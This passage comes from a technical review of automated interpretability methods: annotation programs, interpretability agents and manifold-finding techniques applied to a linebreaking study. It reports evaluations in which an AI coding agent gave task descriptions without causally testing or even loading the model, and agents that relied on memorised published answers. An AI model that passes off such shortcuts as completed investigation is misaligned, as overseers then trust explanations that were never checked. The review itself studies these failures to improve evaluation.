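Patel and colleagues built the simplest program. They studied Gemma-2-2B and used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini for every annotation step. For each feature in the pruned graph, they gave GPT-5 mini five texts that activate it and the words it most promotes and suppresses, and GPT-5 mini wrote a short description. One feature on the Dallas prompt activates on words such as "in" and "from" when a place name follows, so its label is "say capital city".

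GPT-5 mini then groups the descriptions in three phases:

1. It receives the 50 features with the most influence on the output and sorts them into named groups, leaving out any that seem irrelevant.
2. It receives the remaining features in batches of 50 and assigns each to an existing group, a new group or no group.
3. It reviews the result, merging equivalent groups, moving misplaced features and dropping groups that have no clear connection to the prompt.

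The instructions distinguish a feature that represents Texas from one that promotes "Texas" as the next word. But the program sorts features only by their descriptions. It doesn't use the arrows in the graph or each feature's layer and position in the prompt.

On 100 questions about capitals, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country, the program produced a group for the middle step in 97 cases. It overlooked relevant features in two others, and in the last one the pruned graph contained none. Suppressing the middle-step groups lowered the probability of the correct answer and amplifying them raised it, so the groups affect the output. However, the prompts all follow one template, and the instructions seem well suited to them. The instructions repeatedly tell GPT-5 mini to prefer the name of a specific place to a general category, with California as an example.

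### Grouping features by influence

A feature's activating texts mostly show what is happening at the word where it is active. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *ADAG* that these texts miss influences from much earlier words and effects on much later ones. They found that the 8 preceding tokens explained the activation of an MLP neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct well only in the first three layers.

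ADAG therefore gives each neuron an attribution profile with two parts. The input part measures how much each word in the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation, and the output part measures how much the neuron raised or lowered each of the likeliest next words. For neurons $i$ and $j$ on prompt $c$, let $a_{ij}^{(c)}$ be the cosine similarity of their input parts and $b_{ij}^{(c)}$ that of their output parts. With $[x]_+$ meaning $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise, the overall similarity is

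$$S_{ij}=\frac{1}{|C_{ij}|}\sum_{c\in C_{ij}}\frac{2\,[a_{ij}^{(c)}]_+\,[b_{ij}^{(c)}]_+}{[a_{ij}^{(c)}]_+ + [b_{ij}^{(c)}]_+},$$

where $C_{ij}$ is the set of prompts on which both neurons survive pruning. If they never appear together, the similarity is 0.

The fraction is a harmonic mean, which is high only if both similarities are high. Suppose two neurons both respond to "Dallas" and have an input similarity of 0.9. If their output similarity is 0.8, the harmonic mean is about 0.85. If it is only 0.1, the harmonic mean falls to 0.18, while an ordinary average would be 0.5. If one neuron promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it, their output similarity is negative and the result is 0. The zero matters because a group of neurons with opposite effects can appear to do nothing when a researcher switches it off.

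ADAG next applies spectral clustering, which treats the neurons as a network with links of strength $S_{ij}$ and divides it into groups with strong links inside them. With 16 groups, only 0.1% of the pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects on the outputs, compared with 14.4% when k-means, a standard method, was applied directly to the profiles. The researchers still choose the number of groups by hand and used 64 for the capitals.

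A language model called the explainer names each group. It receives the prompts with the words that most influence the group highlighted, and writes a description. A second model, the simulator, receives only the description and the prompts without highlighting, and predicts how strongly each word influences the group. The description's score is the correlation between these predictions and the true values. A similar procedure describes and scores the group's effect on the output.

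Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with an expert's, using eight groups that people had assembled earlier for the Dallas question. For inputs, the human descriptions averaged 0.779 and the machine's 0.774. For outputs, the averages were 0.648 and 0.812. The comparison favored the machine, though, because the researchers kept whichever of its 20 descriptions for each group scored highest on the same measure. Some machine descriptions were still poor despite the high averages. For the inputs of the group that promotes "Austin", the machine's best attempt scored only 0.437, compared with 0.665 for the human description.

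The stronger evidence comes from switching groups off. Llama normally answers "Austin" with a probability of 96.5%. Switching off the group labeled "Dallas Texas" lowered that probability to 52.7% and raised the probability of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. When a group that promotes the names of capitals was switched off, the model answered "Texas". Both effects fit the labels. Switching off any of the other 23 groups tested on this prompt left "Austin" at about 88% or higher, so most of the labels were not comparably tested.

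### Grouping features by their responses to test prompts

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) replaced most of the language model's judgment with fixed rules. A language model writes four or five test prompts that resemble the original but vary its concepts, and the program records where each feature is most active in each one. They posted the paper in November 2025 and revised it in June 2026.

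One feature in Gemma-2-2B shows why this helps. On the Dallas prompt it is most active on "is", so it could be a feature for that word. On the test prompts it is most active on "is", "the" or "as", and "capital" comes next each time. The program therefore labels it as a feature that promotes "capital".

The rules apply in a fixed order. A feature that is consistently most active on one content word represents that word. A feature that is most active on function words such as "is" and "the", and is in layer 7 or later, promotes a nearby content word. A feature whose activity is spread thinly over the prompt represents a relation. Most of the remaining features represent a broader concept. Features with the same role and name form a supernode. A researcher can check which threshold put a feature in its group, but Birardi and Paulo adjusted the thresholds on pilot examples and did not measure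 how much the results depend on them.

They tested the groups by trying to swap one answer for another. To turn the capital of Ohio into that of Texas, for example, they suppressed the features labeled for Ohio, amplified those labeled for Texas, and checked whether the model answered "Austin". Across the other 49 states, swaps to Texas succeeded 40 times with the automatic labels, 38 times with human labels, and never with random features. The program chose the features to suppress in both the automatic and human cases, so this compares only the features that were amplified. The human annotators also needed far fewer features, grouping 21 on the Dallas graph while the program grouped 458.

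The method worked less well on some other subjects. Swaps succeeded for 72.8% of all pairs of states and 77.8% of pairs of book characters, but for only 41.7% of products and their founders and 18.9% of paintings and their painters. No control exceeded 7.6%. The researchers counted a pair as a success if any of seven combinations of groups worked, and they tried other strengths when the default failed. The percentages therefore measure how often at least one use of the labels can redirect the model, which is an easier test than predicting in advance which use will work.

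### Fifty dollars or a thousand hours

Running Patel and colleagues' program costs about $0.05 for a graph pruned to 40 to 80 features and about $0.60 for one with around 585. A thousand of the smaller graphs would cost about $50. A person who takes 1 to 2 hours per graph would need 1,000 to 2,000 hours to read them.

| Annotator | Reported cost | Cost scaled to 1,000 graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 to 2 hours per graph | 1,000 to 2,000 hours |
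| Patel and colleagues, small graphs | $0.05 per graph | $50 |
| Patel and colleagues, dense graphs | $0.60 per graph | $600 |
| Birardi and Paulo | 14 to 24 minutes on one L4 processor | 233 to 400 processor-hours |
| Arora and colleagues, tracing and profiles only | 10,000 addition prompts in 6 hours on four processors | 2.4 processor-hours |

The rows cover different work. Patel and colleagues' figures include only the calls to GPT-5 mini. They leave out computing the graphs, training the dictionary, and collecting the example texts, which the program took from Neuronpedia. Birardi and Paulo's figure includes computing the graph. Arora and colleagues' figure leaves out grouping and naming the neurons. None of the figures includes the time people spent writing and adjusting the instructions or rules, although that time per graph falls as the number of graphs grows.

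The comparison with a person also overlooks a difference in what the two produce. Someone who spends two hours on a graph usually either understands it or knows that it makes no sense. The program produces a labeled graph whether or not it makes sense, and Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of their prompts. If a researcher needs 10 minutes to check each automatic annotation, 1,000 graphs take 167 hours. That is still 6 to 12 times faster than working by hand, but paying for those hours makes the $50 almost irrelevant to the total cost.

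Patel and colleagues also tried to reduce the checking. They annotated 1,000 graphs for unfinished passages from Wikipedia and had GPT-5.4, a larger OpenAI model, rate each one for signs of interesting computation, such as a hidden middle step. They used the ratings to choose 10 graphs for people to review and found two interesting.

One text described a highway that "begins to follow the North", and Gemma predicted "Fork". Many active features concerned rivers, although the text had not mentioned water. The model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River", which suggests that it was already preparing to name a river. The other text was about a film that had won the Academy Award for "Best", and the graph had a separate group of features for each of several award categories.

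This is a cheap way to look for curiosities, at roughly $25 per interesting graph, excluding the cost of the ratings. Nobody reviewed the other 990, so the number of interesting graphs the filter missed is largely unknown.

### Recognizable groups and correct mechanisms

Patel and colleagues compared their groups with those in the 15 human-annotated graphs. They also had a language model describe each group. To test the description, they had another model use it to pick the group's feature from ten feature descriptions, and to pick out which five of ten texts had activated the group's features.

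| Grouping | Picked the right feature | Picked the right texts | Features grouped per graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% | Not reported |
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 33.7 |
| Program, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 26.9 |
| Program, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 207.5 |

The program scores as well as people on texts and higher on features, but part of its lead may come from how the test is built. The wrong options come from features that the annotator left ungrouped. A person who groups 34 features leaves out many relevant ones, which make difficult wrong options. The full program has already grouped most of the relevant features, so its wrong options are more likely to concern grammar or punctuation and are easier to reject. The 15 prompts are also not very varied, since three of them ask which sport Michael Jordan plays, in different languages.

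More fundamentally, the tests measure whether the members of a group have something recognizable in common. A group labeled "digits" can pass easily without explaining how the model adds. Patel and colleagues showed this by running the program on graphs for about 200 addition problems. Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds along two paths, one that estimates the size of the sum and one that computes the last digit exactly. Only 12 of the program's 1,885 groups had names that referred to any arithmetic mechanism. Most had names such as "plus sign" or "digit tokens". Yet on a sample of 20 of these graphs, the groups scored 87% on picking the feature and 70% on picking the texts.

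The swaps and ablations are better tests because they check what a group does to the output. But they can also succeed when the explanation is incomplete. For example, amplifying the features for Texas can produce "Austin" even if no one knows how the model gets from a state to its capital.

### What the programs would probably miss in wrapped text

None of the three teams reports a test on linebreaking, so the following is an inference from how their programs work.

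ADAG measures influence by following gradients backward through the model, but it stops them at the QK part of each attention head. In the aluminum prompt, the boundary heads use that part to compare the count of 42 with the line width of 50. ADAG could still follow what the OV part copies from the previous newline, so it would probably connect the newline to the neurons that respond to the approaching end of the line, and describe those neurons as responding to newlines. It would miss how the words on the current line affect the result by changing where the heads attend, and so would miss the comparison between count and width.

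The final decision would be easier to find, because the space remaining and the length of "aluminum" are already represented at the same word. ADAG's account could therefore look complete while leaving out the most important comparison, which Gurnee and colleagues needed their extended method to find. Arora and colleagues suggest adding QK attributions to the profiles in future work, so this gap may be temporary.

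The other two programs start from graphs that also take the attention weights as given. Patel and colleagues' instructions discard groups based on punctuation, typography or sentence structure, which could easily include the counting features. Their Wikipedia search also excluded passages where the next token was punctuation, so it was unlikely to include a line break.

Birardi and Paulo's test prompts have roughly the same length and structure as the original. This helps isolate a concept such as Texas, but the character count hardly changes, so two counting features with overlapping ranges could respond almost identically to all of the prompts. Test prompts of very different lengths would separate the two features, but someone would first have to suspect that length mattered.

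### Agents that test their own explanations

An agent, a language model that can run code and choose its next step from the results, might decide that it needs a different kind of test prompt, which a fixed program cannot do. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) built an agent that proposes a description of a feature, then writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar texts that should not. It runs the texts through the model and revises the description where the predictions fail.

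In one case, the initial label referred to expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting. The agent's revised labels also specified informal French, which turned out to be the main thing the feature responded to. The newline features needed the same kind of correction, because a plausible label had missed the property that mattered.

The overall percentages alone don't show that revising labels improves them. A revised label ranked above the original for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each original label was ranked against up to four revised ones. With four revised labels as good as the original, a random ranking would put a revised label first 80% of the time. That benchmark is too high if the revised labels closely resemble one another, so revision may still help.

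The same system can search for features if someone supplies groups of prompts to compare, such as Spanish and French texts. In principle, a researcher could give it texts cut off after 10, 40 and 70 characters, and it might find the counting features. The researcher would still have to think of grouping the texts by character count.

Other agents try to explain attention heads and MLP layers. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested an agent called HyVE on 84 small transformers whose mechanisms were known by design. They gave HyVE the relevant components and asked it to work out what each one did. Depending on the language model it used, HyVE assigned up to 79% of the components to the correct role out of five broad options and correctly described up to 83% of the overall tasks.

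The agents usually formed a reasonable hypothesis. They failed more often at testing it, because the planned experiment did not cover the whole claim or the code did not run. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran code successfully 93% of the time but planned weaker experiments.

Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on ten components that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. HyVE explained eight correctly with Claude, six with GPT-5.4, and only one with Gemini 3.1 Pro, although Gemini had given the best explanations on the small transformers. Success on small models built for the purpose therefore may not predict success on an ordinary one. Even at Claude's rate of 80% per component, an explanation with five components would be entirely correct only about a third of the time if the errors were independent ($0.8^5\approx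 0.33$).

An agent can also give the right answer without investigating the model. In a comparison on 31 of the small transformers, Khan and colleagues let Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming agent, work without HyVE's fixed procedure. It described the overall tasks as accurately as HyVE did, but it ran a causal test in only 15 cases, and in four it inferred the answer from the examples without loading the model.

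Such results are harder to judge when the model may remember published findings. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components from six published studies, including those for the names and colored-objects tasks that Merullo and colleagues compared. The agent made about 14 tool calls per component, yet it did no better overall than the same model given a standard set of results in a single request. The researchers found signs that the model remembered the published answer to at least one task and could guess others from superficial clues. The linebreaking study is now published too, so a model trained on it could describe boundary heads without finding any.

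The published answers are not always reliable either. One attention head in Pythia-160M was labeled as attending to the previous token, but when Haklay and colleagues checked 150 other texts, that token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

### An agent that runs a whole study

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to automating a complete case study. Given a topic, the system searches a collection of 13,000 studies for ideas, proposes a hypothesis and chooses from 32 experimental methods. It then runs the experiments, checks whether the results hold under other conditions, and revises the hypothesis or the experiment if they don't. People set the aim and can intervene at any stage. Wang and colleagues report that the system carried out experiments more reliably than Claude Code in a comparison based on reproducing 16 papers.

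In one study, the system investigated how models separate facts from people's beliefs. For example, in one prompt James believes the World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is in New Jersey. The model should answer "New Jersey" when asked where the final is and "Los Angeles" when asked where James believes it is.

In Pythia-1B, switching off one attention head cut accuracy on questions about the person's belief from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on questions about the fact remained at 71%. Switching off three other heads cut accuracy on questions about the fact from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on questions about the belief to 100%.

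This is a causal result, and it covers several steps that the annotation programs leave to people. It is not yet clear whether the three heads deal with beliefs in particular or only stop the model from repeating the place it has just read. A model that always repeated that place would also get every belief question right and every factual question wrong. Prompts that mention Los Angeles without stating anyone's beliefs could help separate these explanations. The ablations also show which heads matter but not how they compute their outputs, whereas the rotation in linebreaking does explain the computation.

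### Matching the linebreaking study step by step

Automated methods now exist for parts of most steps in the linebreaking study, but no single system has carried out all of them on a similar task.

| Step in the linebreaking study | Closest automated work | What people still have to supply or check |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a behavior and propose a mechanism | Wang and colleagues' system proposes hypotheses | The aim, and whether the hypothesis is worth testing |
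| Compute and prune the graph | Routine software | A trained dictionary, unless the method uses neurons |
| Label and group features | The three annotation programs | Whether the groups reveal a mechanism |
| Tell similar newline features apart | Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent tests and revises labels | Evidence that it works for hidden quantities such as a count |
| Find every feature for a known quantity | The same agent compares groups of prompts | Prompts sorted by the right quantity |
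| Explain the attention heads | HyVE explains components one at a time | The list of components, and a check of each explanation |
| Discover the curve and the rotation | None of these systems | The geometric idea and the analysis |
| Design and run causal tests | HyVE and Wang and colleagues' system | Whether the test covers the whole claim |

An agent might also have shortened Gurnee and colleagues' failed first attempt with probes. It could write scripts to compute dozens of candidate quantities, such as characters, tokens or words since the last newline, and test each one at every layer. Trying many candidates could partly replace knowing which quantity to look for, as long as the right one is on the list and a script can compute it.

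## Finding and using geometric structure

None of the agents or annotation programs has found anything like the rotation in the boundary heads. They describe features and components instead, and even a correct list of features can be much harder to follow than a simpler description, where one exists. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra difficulty the complexity tax.

In linebreaking, the extra complexity of a feature-by-feature description is easy to see where the model compares the character count with the line width. Ten features cover the count. If ten more cover the width, describing a boundary head takes 100 numbers, one attention strength for each pair of a count feature and a width feature. The geometric description needs two curves and a rotation that moves the count a few places ahead. Both descriptions can predict where the head attends, but the rotation also suggests that other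 heads might use different offsets, which led the researchers to look for such heads.

The researchers could draw the curve only because they had labeled every token with its count and so knew which activations to average. Averaging largely cancels out topic, grammar and most other influences, so the averages differ mainly because of the count. Several newer methods require researchers to know less in advance.

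### Comparing proposed shapes

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, developed a method for researchers who have labels and some idea of the shape. The researcher states the shape as a rule for how far apart any two labels should be. For calendar dates, let $y$ run from 0 on January 1 to 1 on December 31, and let $\delta=|y_i-y_j|$. If the dates lie along a line, their distance is $\delta$, so January 1 and December 31 are as far apart as possible. If they lie around a circle, the distance is

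$$d(y_i,y_j)=2\sin\left(\pi\min(\delta,1-\delta)\right),$$

which puts those two days in the same place and the start of July on the opposite side.

A program then looks for a linear map $W$ from the activations $x$ to a space of three dimensions in which the distances match the rule as closely as possible. It minimizes

$$\sum_{i<j}\left(\lVert W(x_i-x_j)\rVert^2-d(y_i,y_j)^2\right)^2.$$

It scores the fit on texts it has not used, using stress, which is the sum of the squared errors in the distances divided by the sum of the squared ideal distances. If every distance were 10% too short, the stress would be 0.01.

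Tiblias and colleagues compared seven shapes: a line, a semicircle, a logarithmic version of each, two kinds of circle, and a set of equally spaced clusters in which every pair is the same distance apart. Their prompts describe three people who do something at different dates, times of day or intervals, and ask the model to pick one. Across more than 60,000 fits, the best shapes were mostly the expected ones and were similar in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. Adding noise along the fitted directions made the answers worse, while equal noise in random directions had a negligible effect. The best shape could change when a different question followed the same facts, so a shape found on one kind of prompt may not hold on another.

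Different shapes often score so closely that the researchers needed repeated cross-validation and significance tests to choose between them. The selected shape is also only the best of those someone proposed. The count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku has ripples, and in the simplified version with two circles, counts 45 characters apart are farther from each other than counts 75 apart (1.58 against 1.26). On a plain circle of 150 counts, those 75 apart are the farthest. A researcher who already suspected the ripples could add the rippled curve to the list by writing down its distances.

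### Learning the shape from labeled examples

Alexander Modell, first author of the earlier study of colors, dates and years, removed the need to propose a shape. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, starts from activations $x_i$ paired with known values $z_i$, such as the title of a song and its release date. An ordinary probe tries to predict $z$ itself. His Manifold Probe also chooses what to predict, by looking for the function $f$ of the date that a linear probe can predict best:

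$$\min_{f,w,b}\ \sum_i\left(f(z_i)-w^{\top}x_i-b\right)^2.$$

The function must have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, since otherwise $f=0$ would give a perfect but useless fit. Penalties discourage very wiggly functions and large probe weights.

The program repeats the search, requiring each new function to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones. It then uses regression to find the direction $u_k$ in which the model encodes each function, and adds the parts together:

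$$\phi(z)=u_1f_1(z)+u_2f_2(z)+\dots+u_df_d(z).$$

If a model stored 150 counts evenly around a circle, the first two functions would be a cosine and a sine of the count. Plotting one against the other would show the circle without anyone having to propose it first.

Modell tested the probe on Llama 2-7b with 29,503 songs, books and films from 1950 to 2020 and 17,381 places in the mainland United States, using half of each set for training. In the middle of the model, the easiest function of time to predict was close to the year itself. After he rotated the top five functions to make them easier to interpret, they roughly separated the decades. A linear probe predicted these rotated functions only moderately well on new titles, with $R^2$ between 0.34 and 0.44. Many functions of location picked out single states, and the most predictable one scored higher than latitude or longitude, which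 an ordinary probe for either coordinate would have missed.

He also tried to make the model give a different release year for 1,400 titles by adding points from the time curve to the activations. This had some success, depending on the target year, and worked best around layers 8 and 14. It had no effect from layer 20 onward. The curve therefore influences the answer, at least in the earlier layers.

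The method assumes that the labeled value is independent of everything else in the text. Release dates do not fully satisfy this assumption because musical styles change over time, so a function that picks out the 1990s might partly reflect genre. Text wrapped at a single width violates it completely, because the character count always determines how many characters remain in the line. The method may also need tens of thousands of labeled examples for a large model. A script can easily produce that many labels, but having people judge how harmful each request is would be expensive.

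### Grouping features without labels

A sparse dictionary can be trained without labels, but it breaks curves into pieces. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained dictionaries of five designs on Llama-3.1-8B and checked how they represented known concepts such as years, colors and temperatures. The dictionaries spread each curve over far more features than the number of dimensions it occupied, and these features were partly redundant. To represent years, most dictionaries used some features that responded to the last digit and others that carried information about the decade.

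To put the pieces back together, a program has to work out which features belong to the same curve. Features that are active together are obvious candidates, but the features for 20 and 100 characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku are never active on the same token. What connects them is that one tends to rule out the other. Bhalla and colleagues therefore used the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets and which can represent both kinds of connection. Their procedure has four steps:

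1. Run the language model on a large body of text and record whether each feature $i$ is active ($s_i=1$) or inactive ($s_i=-1$) at each token.
2. Fit the probabilities of the activity patterns with
$$p(s)\propto\exp\left(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i h_is_i\right).$$
The term $h_i$ accounts for how often a feature is active in general. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the direct connection between two features, given the state of all the others.
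3. Ignore the signs of the couplings and use a standard community-detection program to divide the features into groups with strong couplings inside them.
4. Apply principal component analysis to each group's activations, and keep the groups in which a few directions capture most of the variation.

When feature $j$ becomes active, the odds that feature $i$ is active change by a factor of $e^{4J_{ij}}$. A coupling of 0.5 therefore raises the odds about 7.4 times, and a coupling of −0.5 lowers them by the same factor. If two features are often active together only because both respond to source code, a third feature for source code can account for this, and the coupling between the two can be close to zero.

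The count features in Claude 3.5 Haiku look like a favorable case for the method. Ten features form 45 pairs. If the 9 neighboring pairs had positive couplings and the other 36 had negative ones, the average sign would be $(9-36)/45=-0.6$. Because the grouping step ignores signs, the negative couplings would help keep the features in one group. This is an inference, since Bhalla and colleagues did not try the method on wrapped text.

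They compared the Ising couplings with four other ways of measuring whether two features belong together. For this test they used labels to pick the top three features for each of three concepts: colors, days of the week and temperature.

| Measure | What it compares | Separation of the three concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | The features' directions | Failed |
| Pearson correlation | How strongly the features are active | Failed |
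| Pointwise mutual information | Joint activity against what chance would give | Less clean than the best two |
| Conditional co-activation | How often one feature is active when the other is | Among the best two |
| Ising couplings | Direct connections, given the other features | Among the best two |

The failure of cosine similarity matters because an earlier method for finding curves clustered features by direction. But conditional co-activation separated the concepts about as well as the Ising couplings did, and it is much simpler to compute. The test used only nine features, chosen using labels, so it gives little evidence about which measure would work better across a whole dictionary.

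More evidence comes from an artificial data set for which the researchers knew the right answer. They mixed 48 shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, and trained dictionaries of 512 features on the mixture. The couplings matched the true groups best when the dictionary used about 8 to 16 features at a time. The groups were faint when it used fewer, because different shapes shared features, and when it used more, the features for a single shape split into several groups.

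In Llama-3.1-8B, the full procedure recovered temperature, colors and political bias without labels. It also found one previously undescribed curve, representing how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is. Bhalla and colleagues report no steering test of the new curve and do not say how many of the other groups were meaningless. They call such recovery "possible but unreliable" because many features respond to several things, which blurs the couplings.

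The number of feature pairs could also be a problem. The dictionary they used had 32,768 features, which form about 537 million pairs. The 10 million features in the linebreaking study would form about 50 trillion. Skipping pairs that are never active together would save computation, but it would also discard the negative connections the method relies on.

Even if the method found the count curve, the curve would be unlabeled, and people would still need to work out what changes along it. Because the curve puts the tokens in order, a script could help by checking which of many candidate quantities, such as characters, words or tokens since the newline, follows that order most closely.

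### Training a model toward the ideal curve

Todd and colleagues instead used known geometry to train a model. They tested whether Llama-3.1-8B would break lines better if they trained its count curve to be more regular, without ever training it on the correct next token.

They added a small set of trainable weights to layers 0 to 5 and left the original weights unchanged. At layer 5, they set an ideal position for each character count $v$ on a helix:

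$$u_v=\left(\cos\frac{2\pi v}{155},\ \sin\frac{2\pi v}{155},\ \frac{v}{155}\right).$$

They rotated and scaled the helix to line up with the model's existing curve, which gave a target $\mu_v$ for each count, and then minimized

$$\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v\in V}\frac{\lVert\hat\mu_v-\mu_v\rVert^2}{r_0^2}+\lambda\left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma_0}-\tau\right)^2.$$

The first term pulls the average activation for each count, $\hat\mu_v$, toward its target, and $r_0$ sets the scale. The second term controls the scatter of individual tokens around their averages. The original scatter is $\sigma_0$, and with $\tau=0.5$ the target was half of that.

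For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of added weights in the ordinary way, on correct next tokens. They trained both versions on 1,600 documents wrapped at widths from 20 to 150 characters and tested them on other documents at widths of up to 300. Geometric training cut the error from 13.5 characters to 7.3, and ordinary training cut it to 4.6, so geometric training achieved about 70% of the ordinary improvement. Most of the gap came from prompts with one to three earlier lines. With five or more, their errors differed by about 0.4 characters. This makes sense if geometric training improves the count but does less to help the model infer the width from a few lines.

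The result seems to confirm that the helix matters, but the other targets they tried complicate this.

| Training target | Average error in characters |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 13.5 |
| Correct next tokens | 4.6 |
| Ideal helix | 7.3 |
| The count itself, read by one linear probe | 7.9 |
| Circular part of the helix only | 8.2 |
| Evenly spaced points on a line | 8.4 |
| The model's own curve, enlarged | 9.0 |
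| Ideal helix in three random directions | 10.6 |
| Ideal helix in the three main directions of the count curve | 13.2 |

Training a single probe direction to give the right count produced about 90% of the helix's improvement, and even a helix in random directions produced almost half. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from making the early layers compute the count more accurately, whatever shape the training imposes. The last row also fits the geometric account poorly, because removing those three directions seriously damages linebreaking, yet imposing an ideal helix on them hardly helped.

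Ordinary training also left the helix almost as irregular as before. An ideal helix explained 69% of the variation before training and 73% after it, compared with 93% after geometric training. Ordinary training still produced smaller errors than geometric training.

The months experiment gives stronger evidence for the geometry. It used 1,074 questions of the form "What month is four months after June?", and the model trained only on those where the month number and the offset total at most 24. Todd and colleagues trained the representations of the two inputs at layer 18 toward ideal circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20. This produced the rise from 36.3% to 73.3% mentioned earlier, while ordinary training reached 71.9%.

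The shape made more difference here. Training probes to give the two numbers directly reached only 45.9% accuracy, while enlarging the model's own imperfect circles reached 61.9%. Circles in random planes lowered accuracy to 28.4%, and using the right planes with the positions shuffled lowered it to 10.2%. Surprisingly, training only the period of 2, which encodes whether a number is odd or even, reached about 63%.

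Geometric training's small lead over ordinary training means little, because both figures come from the settings that did best on the full set of questions. When the researchers chose settings using only sums from 25 to 36, both methods averaged 62.8%. A fairer comparison uses 85 pairs of runs with matching settings. In those runs, geometric training averaged 47.3% on sums from 37 to 96 and ordinary training averaged 35.8%, so geometric training may generalize better to sums far outside the training range.

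Geometric training still needs labels, either the count at each token or the month and offset in each question, and those labels are enough to work out the correct output too. For linebreaking, ordinary training gave better results and did less damage elsewhere. It lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 65.4% to 64.9%, while geometric training lowered it to 62.5%. The geometric method would be more useful where someone knows the internal quantity but not the right answer. Todd and colleagues suggest this could be the case for scientific models trained on biological data.

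### Copying the trained geometry into the original model

Copying the improved curve into the original model barely helped in either task. Accuracy on months reached only 37.3%, and the linebreaking error fell only to 12.9 characters. If later layers used only the curve, copying it should have made the original model perform as well as the trained one.

The later layers can't explain this, because they are identical in the two models. The linebreaking experiment added weights only in layers 0 to 5. Copying the entire layer 5 activation does reproduce the full improvement, so the later layers must be using information outside the three helix coordinates.

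To find out how widely the improvement had spread, Todd and colleagues copied the directions in which the original and trained activations differed most. For months, copying 16 of these directions raised accuracy to 68.9%. Replacing the copied values with their average over all questions with the same sum still gave 60.5%, while averaging over questions with the same offset gave only 22.2%. Training the circles for the two inputs apparently led the model to form a cleaner representation of their sum, in directions that had not been trained.

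For linebreaking, the improvement was much more spread out. At layer 5, copying 64 directions made no difference, and even copying 1,024 of the 4,096 recovered only about 68% of the gain. At layers 14 to 20, copying 64 directions recovered the same amount. The early layers seem to spread the relevant information across many directions, and later layers seem to gather it into fewer. Todd and colleagues did not identify this information. It could include other copies of the count, the number of characters remaining or something else that improves along with them.

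These results don't contradict the patching experiment in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where changing six dimensions was enough to change the model's decision. That experiment gave the model a different count, while this one tried to make an existing count more precise. A coarse change might work through the curve alone even if precision depends on other directions. For Llama, the helix seems to describe only part of how the model keeps count. It is accurate enough to serve as a training target, but it leaves out most of what makes the trained model better.

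### What these tools save

The methods that need labels would have saved little time on linebreaking, because drawing the curves was quick once Gurnee and colleagues knew which quantities to measure. If grouping features without labels becomes reliable, it could help researchers find those quantities by showing that dozens of similar features form one ordered curve.

None of the tools explains how the model computes with a curve. Steering along the curve can show that position on it affects the output, as when Bhalla and colleagues moved activations from "Wednesday" toward "Thursday" and the probabilities of the answers changed smoothly. But this test can't distinguish a rotation from a lookup table, and Llama represents the months on a circle of 12 but uses ordinary addition to calculate with them. Finding the algorithm still requires examining the attention heads and MLP layers that read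 the curve. A script could do part of this, such as the boundary-head scan suggested earlier for replications, but only for a kind of computation that someone had already thought to look for.

### Concepts without a natural order

Some concepts come in degrees but have no agreed unit. Bhalla and colleagues found that Llama represents a text's formality roughly along a line. Their search, which used no labels, recovered political bias as well as the new curve for scientific uncertainty. A model could represent how harmful an answer might be in the same way. Researchers studying refusal could then measure that curve, but they would have to check whether it follows harm itself or only alarming words.

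Other concepts have a structure more complex than a single line. Places, for example, can form a hierarchy of regions and countries. Tiblias and colleagues' method can test any shape that a researcher can express as distances, not just curves.

For unrelated categories, the closest of the seven shapes is the set of clusters, in which any two categories are the same distance apart. Four categories fit in three dimensions as the corners of a tetrahedron, but 100 unrelated names would need 99 dimensions. Because all the distances are equal, the shape doesn't help explain how the model gets from one category to another. A list of features may already be the simplest description, in which case there would be no complexity tax to remove.

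## From one explained behavior to a safety audit

Someone explaining why a model refuses a request knows which behavior to study. In a safety audit, the people deciding whether a model is safe to release may not know what behavior they are looking for or what kind of text would trigger it. They often need to claim that the model will not do something, which is harder than explaining something it does. They also have to finish while the company can still change its plans.

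The linebreaking study is a useful comparison because an audit built on explanations of that quality would have to meet all of these demands. Gurnee and colleagues did not design the study to meet them.

### Searching for a behavior nobody has named

The linebreaking researchers already knew that Claude 3.5 Haiku could wrap text, so they could write a script that produced examples and labeled every token. An auditor who doesn't suspect a particular behavior can't write such a script. Reading through the features instead is a poor substitute, because the counting features looked like ordinary newline features until someone sorted them by character count, and a feature that matters for safety could look just as ordinary.

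Tracing sometimes reveals things researchers did not expect. When Anthropic's team examined rhyming poems, they set out to show that Claude 3.5 Haiku does not plan ahead, and found that it does. But they had chosen the poems, so the unexpected finding was only about how the model did something they were already studying.

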